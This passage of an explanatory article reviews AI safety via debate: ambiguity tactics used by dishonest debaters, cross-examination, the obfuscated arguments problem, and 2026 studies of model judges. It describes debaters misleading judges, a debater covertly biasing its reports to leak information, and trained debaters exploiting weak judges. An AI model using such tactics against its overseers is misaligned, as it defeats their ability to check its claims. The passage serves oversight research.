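3. Each debater concedes or challenges the objections against them.
4. One challenged objection becomes the topic of the next round. To be cautious, the researchers let the dishonest debater choose which one.

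The debate ends when no challenged objections remain or when it reaches a fixed number of rounds. The judge then decides whether the last claim is more accurate and helpful with the objection attached or without it, and the winner of that round wins the debate.

An objection in this format can add a qualification that makes a claim more accurate, so it doesn't have to contradict anything. Barnes and Christiano explain in *Debate update*, a sequel from December 2020, that they had debaters argue about which answer is better because it is often unclear whether a claim is true. Their example is "The King of France is bald", which is hard to call true or false when France has no king.

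Contradictions between a debater's own statements matter mainly as evidence of lying. The judge assumes at least one debater is perfectly honest, so a debater should lose if there is compelling evidence that they lied or misled. A wrong ruling that a debater has contradicted themselves could therefore decide the whole debate.

### How one phrase survives two challenges

Recursion made ambiguity a bigger problem. Barnes and colleagues describe the dishonest debater's method with a simple argument for a false conclusion, Y:

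1. X is true.
2. If X is true, then Y is true.

Suppose a debater argues that X is true (step 1) and that X implies Y (step 2), where X is ambiguous and has two reasonable readings. X₁ is true but doesn't imply Y, while X₂ implies Y but is false. The debater claims to have meant X₁ if the opponent challenges step 1, and X₂ if the opponent challenges step 2. Each defence works by itself, but no single reading makes both steps correct. The final round concerns only one step, so the debater never has to give both defences in the same round.

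In the iceberg debate, X was a claim about displacement. An iceberg containing a large air bubble floats in a tub. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills out of the tub.

Suppose the ice weighs 90 kilograms and the bubble holds 10 litres of air, all below the waterline. A floating object displaces its own weight of water, and 90 kilograms of water takes up 90 litres. At first, 80 litres of ice and 10 litres of air are below the surface. After the air escapes and water fills the bubble, the iceberg sinks until 90 litres of ice are below the surface.

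| Reading of "the iceberg's displacement" | Before | After | Does it increase? | Would an increase raise the water level? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume of submerged ice | 80 litres | 90 litres | Yes | Not if the ice only replaces air |
| Volume of submerged ice and air | 90 litres | 90 litres | No | Yes |

The debater needs the first reading to defend the claim that displacement increases, and the second to defend the claim that water spills. The honest debater can point this out, but has very few characters to explain it to a judge who is new to the subject. Barnes and colleagues report that such explanations might sometimes work but didn't seem to work reliably. They expected the problem to be much worse with concepts less familiar than volume and displacement.

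Penalizing ambiguous claims would also punish honest debaters, who make them too. In this debate, even "weight" can mean either mass multiplied by gravity or the downward force the iceberg exerts, which is slightly smaller because the air pushes the iceberg up a little. If a phrase has only two readings, the honest debater can ask which one the opponent means. Ambiguity is harder to handle when there isn't enough space to rule out every reading that would suit the opponent.

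### Questioning an earlier copy of the opponent

Cross-examination is meant to stop a debater from choosing what an ambiguous claim means after seeing the opponent's challenge. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater. The opponent can later ask the copy a question and quote its answer, each limited to 200 characters. The copy doesn't know what happened in the debate after that statement, and copies can't communicate with each other. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so it takes up the judge's time only when a debater quotes from it.

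For the iceberg, the honest debater can ask whether "displacement" means the submerged volume of the ice alone or of the ice and air together. Barnes and colleagues consider what happens next:

- **The copies usually answer "only the ice".** The honest debater challenges the step from displacement to spilled water, because more submerged ice doesn't mean more total displacement.
- **The copies usually answer "the ice and the air".** The honest debater challenges the claim about sinking, because the air escapes instead of sinking with the ice.
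- **The copies give conflicting answers.** The honest debater shows the inconsistency to the judge.
- **The copies refuse to answer or reject both options.** The honest debater rephrases the question and, if that fails, quotes the replies as evidence of evasion.

Barnes and colleagues only hope the response to evasion will work. They argue that a debater must eventually make specific claims to support an answer, and can't rely on a claim that its copy refused to endorse. But they acknowledge that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might defeat the method.

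Their example about prime numbers shows the method working. The dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. Successive rounds narrow this to the claim that there are five primes up to 10, and then to the claim that there are two "between 5 and 10". To reach five, the debater can add the three primes up to 5 (2, 3 and 5) to the two in the upper range. Whether this works depends on "between":

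| Reading of "between 5 and 10" | Primes in the range | "There are two" | Can the debater add the two counts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes 5 | 5 and 7 | True | No, because 5 is in both |
| Excludes 5 | 7 | False | Yes |

When questioned, the dishonest debater says that "between" means greater than 5 and no greater than 10. The honest debater can then attack the claim that this range contains two primes. If the answer had included 5, the honest debater would have attacked the addition instead. This works only because the question comes before the honest debater chooses which step to challenge.

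### Recognizing an inconsistent answer

The judge can easily recognize an inconsistency between "greater than 5" and "5 or greater", but inconsistencies in prose are harder to recognize. Suppose one copy says that the iceberg's displacement is "the part of it under the water", and another says "the ice below the surface". The two answers conflict if "the part of it" includes the trapped air, but agree if it means only the ice. The judge again has to choose a reading, but the honest debater can reduce this problem by asking the copies to choose between two clearly worded options.

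Readers raised this problem in comments on Barnes and colleagues' post. One noted that "dog" and "canine" should count as the same answer when the difference doesn't matter and as different answers when it does. Another suggested allowing only yes-or-no questions, which would make conflicting answers obvious. A dishonest team could always answer "yes", so a third comment proposed asking one copy the question and another copy its opposite. But many ambiguities are hard to expose with a yes-or-no question, especially when the questioner hasn't yet thought of the opponent's preferred reading.

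Repeated questioning can also make an honest debater look inconsistent. The rules let a debater ask a question perhaps ten times and choose which answer to show. If each copy independently gives one of two answers, and the probability of the first is $q$, the probability that ten copies don't all agree is

$$1 - q^{10} - (1-q)^{10}.$$

A debater who is equally likely to give either answer has a 99.8% chance of being caught giving conflicting answers in a set of ten. But an honest debater who misreads the question only 2% of the time will still give conflicting answers in about 18% of such sets, and the opponent can then quote the mistake beside an earlier statement. A judge would need to see how often the debater gave each answer to distinguish an occasional mistake from a changing story.

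People can't be copied, so the 2019 experiments approximated the rule. In one version, if an answer surprises the questioner, the debate returns to the earlier round, the opponent commits to an answer, and the debaters continue from there. This relies on good faith, because a debater who expects to lose could keep returning to earlier rounds. The method is therefore easier to test on people pretending to be dishonest than on a debater who is determined to win.

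In a second version, which the researchers hadn't tested, each side has two members, and one from each side waits outside. If Alice suspects that Bob has changed his meaning, Bob's partner reads only the earlier part of the debate and answers the same question as Bob. Alice's partner then sees both answers and guesses which came from Bob's partner. Alice wins the debate if her partner guesses correctly. Her partner looks for signs that Bob adapted his answer to what happened later, so nobody has to decide whether the two answers contradict each other. But as a commenter noted, a random guess is right half the time, so a debater with less than a 50% chance of winning would gain by making an accusation.

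Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on the debate. They don't report how often judges did so, with or without cross-examination. Their evidence that cross-examination helps consists of worked examples and their own impression from running debates.

### From PSPACE to NEXP

Barnes and colleagues also make a theoretical case, based on how hard a problem debate could solve. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length, however long the computation takes. NEXP is the class of problems for which every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time, so the proof may be exponentially long. NEXP includes everything in PSPACE and is probably much larger.

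Irving and colleagues showed that ordinary debate between ideal debaters can solve any problem in PSPACE, even if the judge can carry out only short computations. Suppose the debaters disagree about the result of a computation with 2ⁿ steps. The dishonest debater states what the computer's memory contains at the start, halfway through and at the end. The final state is wrong, so at least one half of the computation contains an error. The honest debater picks that half, and the process repeats. Twenty rounds narrow a computation of about a million steps to a single step, which the judge can check. Barnes and colleagues claim that cross-examination extends the result from PSPACE to NEXP.

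This works if the debaters can describe the contents of the memory exactly. If the contents are too long to fit into the debate, the dishonest debater has to describe them vaguely. The description of the midpoint may have one reading that follows from the start and another that leads to the claimed result, but none that does both. This is the same trick as with the iceberg, except that there may be exponentially many readings, so a few clarifying questions can't settle which half is wrong.

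Cross-examination lets the honest debater ask a copy of the dishonest debater, taken from the start of the debate, for any single bit of the computation's memory at any step. If the copy tends to give one answer for each bit, its answers form a complete, precise record of a faulty computation. The honest debater can then find the error by repeatedly halving the range of steps that could contain it. In the final round, the dishonest debater must state the few bits involved in one step. If these match the copy's answers, the judge sees that the step is wrong. If one differs, the honest debater asks the copy about that bit and shows the judge the two conflicting values.

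The argument assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, that the honest one can predict how the dishonest one would answer any question, and that the copies have no information about the later debate. It also relies on contradictions being obvious, as they are when one answer gives a bit as 0 and another gives the same bit as 1. In a debate in ordinary language, someone still has to decide whether two answers conflict, and the theoretical result doesn't help with that decision.

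Training models to play this game may also be difficult. A debater does best if it is unpredictable to its opponent, which is a copy of itself, but consistent with its own earlier copies. Barnes and colleagues compare this to two teams playing rock-paper-scissors, in which everyone is a copy of the same player and teammates lose unless they choose the same move. They suspect that the game has no equilibrium, meaning that whatever strategies the two sides use, at least one side could do better by switching.

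### Flaws that neither debater can find

Cross-examination can't help when a debater is wrong but consistent and nobody knows where the error is. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but the argument for it is too long for either of them to find the faulty step.

One example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Nobody has publicly identified these factors, although quick tests show that they exist. The honest debater uses such a test, with a proof that it is reliable. The dishonest debater denies that RSA-2048 has any prime factors, then chooses a number, N, and claims that there are no prime factors below N and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but not which one. Someone who could always tell which one was false could find a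 factor by repeatedly narrowing the range.

The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest proof, that it must contain an error somewhere. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would make debate fail, because the honest debater could probably explain why factoring is much harder than checking the proof. But as far as they could tell, people could construct obfuscated arguments that looked just like honest ones for every physics question they were studying.

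In their recipe, the debater starts with the answer to be defended and picks a related claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and would have about an even chance of being true if it were wrong. The debater then assumes this claim, argues that it supports the answer, and repeats the process. Eventually, the debater is either defending something true or has assumed enough falsehoods to prove almost anything. Even a dishonest debater doesn't know which assumptions are false.

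If the argument ends in 1,024 basic claims and only one is false, an honest debater who chooses a random half at each round has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching it. Checking every claim would find the false one, but would defeat the purpose of debate, which is to let a judge rely on a small part of a large argument.

A smaller example from the 2019 debates was a question about how far water squirts from two pipes. One researcher played both sides. She believed that, ignoring friction, both jets had to go equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could use the Bernoulli principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that one jet goes farther. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't find the mistake.

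In such a case, a rule that derives attacks from contradictions would let the honest debater contradict the conclusion but would not help them identify a false premise. Denying every premise would mean denying many true ones. The judge would have two opposing arguments, as in Dung's example about Nixon. Cross-examination doesn't help the judge choose between them, because the dishonest debater can answer every question consistently.

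Small differences in probability cause a similar problem. In two honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out, the largest disagreement about any final claim was roughly 100% versus 96%. Few judges would call "almost certain" and "very likely" contradictory. But if an argument depends on 30 independent claims all being true, it has a 74% chance of being sound when each claim is 99% likely and only a 29% chance when each is 96% likely. Barnes and Christiano note that the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which they thought was probably unreasonable.

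By the end of 2020, they also thought they had been too optimistic in hoping that debate could verify a claim even if its full justification was too large for anyone to write out. Their revised theoretical claim was that if the debaters can carry out only computations of practical length, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA, a class of problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that can be checked quickly with the help of random numbers.

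### Judge accuracy in recent model debates

More recent experiments use language models as debaters. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, two copies of GPT-4o debated 121 claims about COVID-19 in front of human judges, half of whom were sceptical of mainstream views about the disease. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% before the debates to 70.1% after them. In consultancy, where a single model argued for an assigned answer, accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%. AI judges reached 69.8% with debate, or 78.5% when the researchers gave them the backgrounds and beliefs of particular kinds of people.

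The human judges could question either debater between rounds. This differs from the 2019 cross-examination because the debaters had by then seen the whole exchange and could choose whichever meaning was most useful to them. The study doesn't separate the effect of the questions from the effect of the opposing arguments.

The October 2026 study *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used Claude Opus 4.5 for both debaters. Each made three contributions of up to 100 words about a scientific or technological development. Judges chose between two statements before and after reading the debate. This table gives their accuracy, with results for the models when the researchers hadn't instructed them to hold a particular belief:

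| Judge | Before debate | After debate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | .068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below .01 |
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | .028 |

GPT-5.2's percentages correspond to an increase from 168 to 179 correct answers out of 198. Claude Sonnet 4's decline was slightly larger in percentage points but not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Its accuracy also fell after consultancy, from 84.38% to 76.56%, so the opposing debater probably didn't cause the decline. Most of the models did well before reading any arguments, so they probably already knew many of the facts. Their scores after debate are therefore weak evidence of how well they can judge an argument on a subject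 they don't know.

Because the claims were ambiguous, the researchers expected the debaters, which had been trained to be truthful, to drift towards the same position and word it differently. They therefore required each debater to argue consistently from a broader stance. For example, in a debate about American policy on supersonic aviation in the 1970s, the debater claiming that the policy focused on exploratory research had to argue as if supersonic aircraft had never existed, and the opponent had to argue that they had. This settles part of the claims' interpretation before the debate starts and guarantees that the two sides conflict. The study's main results don't include debates without this requirement, so how it affects accuracy is unknown.

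In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debate on programming problems and visual puzzles with automatically checkable answers. A proposer model gave an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. Compared with consultancy, debate raised the judges' macro F1 by 7 to 16 percentage points for three of the five model combinations tested and made no clear difference for the other two.

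Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked what the critic said. In the three successful combinations, judges did their own checking in 91–100% of their correct verdicts after full debates. In one of the other combinations, the judge, a small open model from OpenAI called gpt-oss-20B, did its own checking in 82% of its correct verdicts after consultancy but only 31% after debate. It tended to summarize what each side had said instead of testing the critic's objection. A judge like this would be badly suited to cross-examination, because it might report that the opponent alleged an inconsistency without comparing the two answers.

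In the successful combinations, the judge gave the same verdict in 94–99% of cases whether it read the whole debate or only the opening statements. Rebuttals may matter more when the dispute depends on what someone meant, because a debater can then answer an objection by redefining a word. That doesn't work when a critic of a computer program gives a specific input on which the program fails.

### Cross-examination without ambiguous language

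Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, use "cross-examination" in a different sense. In the protocol they study, one debater goes through a computation and reports the probability that each new bit is 1. The other accepts or disputes each report. After a dispute, the verifier runs the step many times and compares the result with the report. The first debater loses if the two differ by at least 1/(4d), where d is at least 150 and is larger for computations that are more sensitive to small errors.

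The two sides know in advance exactly what counts as a conflict, so nobody has to interpret a sentence. But with d at 150, this precision would require the verifier to take about 20 million samples to settle one dispute. If the step depends on human judgment, each sample is a separate judgment. The formula behind this estimate comes from a worst-case proof, so a practical version might need far fewer samples.

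Holland and colleagues prove that, even under these strict conditions, a debater can slightly bias the reports to reveal information about an unrelated question without affecting who wins. The amount of information grows with the number of rounds. They illustrate this informally with a debater who has to show that a bridge is unsafe but also wants to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage. The debater can choose true evidence of danger that also points to neglect. A contradiction test would not flag this evidence, because every statement is true.

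Barnes and colleagues had seen a related tactic in 2019. Dishonest debaters sometimes broke a problem down in a misleading way and then made only true claims within that breakdown. Barnes and Christiano therefore let debaters challenge both the claims in a round and whether those claims support the answer. The second kind of challenge is an undercut, and a rule that admits only contradictions would usually exclude it.

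Holland and colleagues' remedy is to look for small errors that lean the same way over many rounds. Averaging over 100 rounds lets the verifier detect a bias ten times smaller than it could from a single report. The equivalent in prose would be to compare a debater's emphasis across a whole debate, but there is no similar formula for doing this. The results are mathematical, and Holland and colleagues didn't test them with human or model judges.

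### Whether anyone scores the contradiction rulings

None of these studies reports, among its main results, how accurately judges decide whether two statements in a debate contradict each other. Elasky and colleagues come closest by recording whether the judge checked the answer for itself, but a judge can check carefully and still be wrong about whether two statements conflict. The two studies of human judges record the judges' answers and confidence. Barnes and colleagues describe inconsistencies in cross-examination but don't say how often judges noticed them.

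*R-Debater* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes speeches for competitive debates. A language model translates the opponent's statements into simplified logical claims and reconstructs the reasoning that connects them. It then looks for contradictions, unsupported assumptions and circular arguments across all of the opponent's turns, and the system uses what it finds to write a rebuttal. Experienced human debaters preferred its speeches to those of other systems in more than 75% of comparisons, but a persuasive rebuttal could still rest on a contradiction that isn't there.

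The accuracy of the final verdict doesn't measure how well a judge rules on contradictions. A judge may overlook an inconsistency and still pick the right answer, since GPT-5.2 could usually do so from background knowledge before it read any debate. A judge may also correctly find that an honest debater made two conflicting statements, then wrongly reject everything that debater said. To measure the rulings, researchers would need to label pairs of statements in each debate as contradictory or not and compare the judge's rulings with those labels.

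The studies also don't compare derived with stipulated attacks. To do so, they would need to show judges the same arguments under two rules. Under the first, judges would count an objection only if it contradicted something the opponent said. Under the second, they could count any objection they found convincing. Debaters would have to prepare separately for each rule, since they would word their objections differently if only contradictions counted.

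The model debaters in the three recent experiments followed written instructions. The researchers didn't train them to win, so they couldn't learn from many debates which ambiguous phrases a particular judge would accept. *Humans Correct Their Judgments* cites a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues in which training with a weaker judge improved accuracy on mathematical problems but also taught debaters to exploit the judge. The people who debated at OpenAI were looking for tactics that would mislead a judge, so their debates may be a better guide to what trained debaters would do with an ambiguous claim, even though they produced no success rate.
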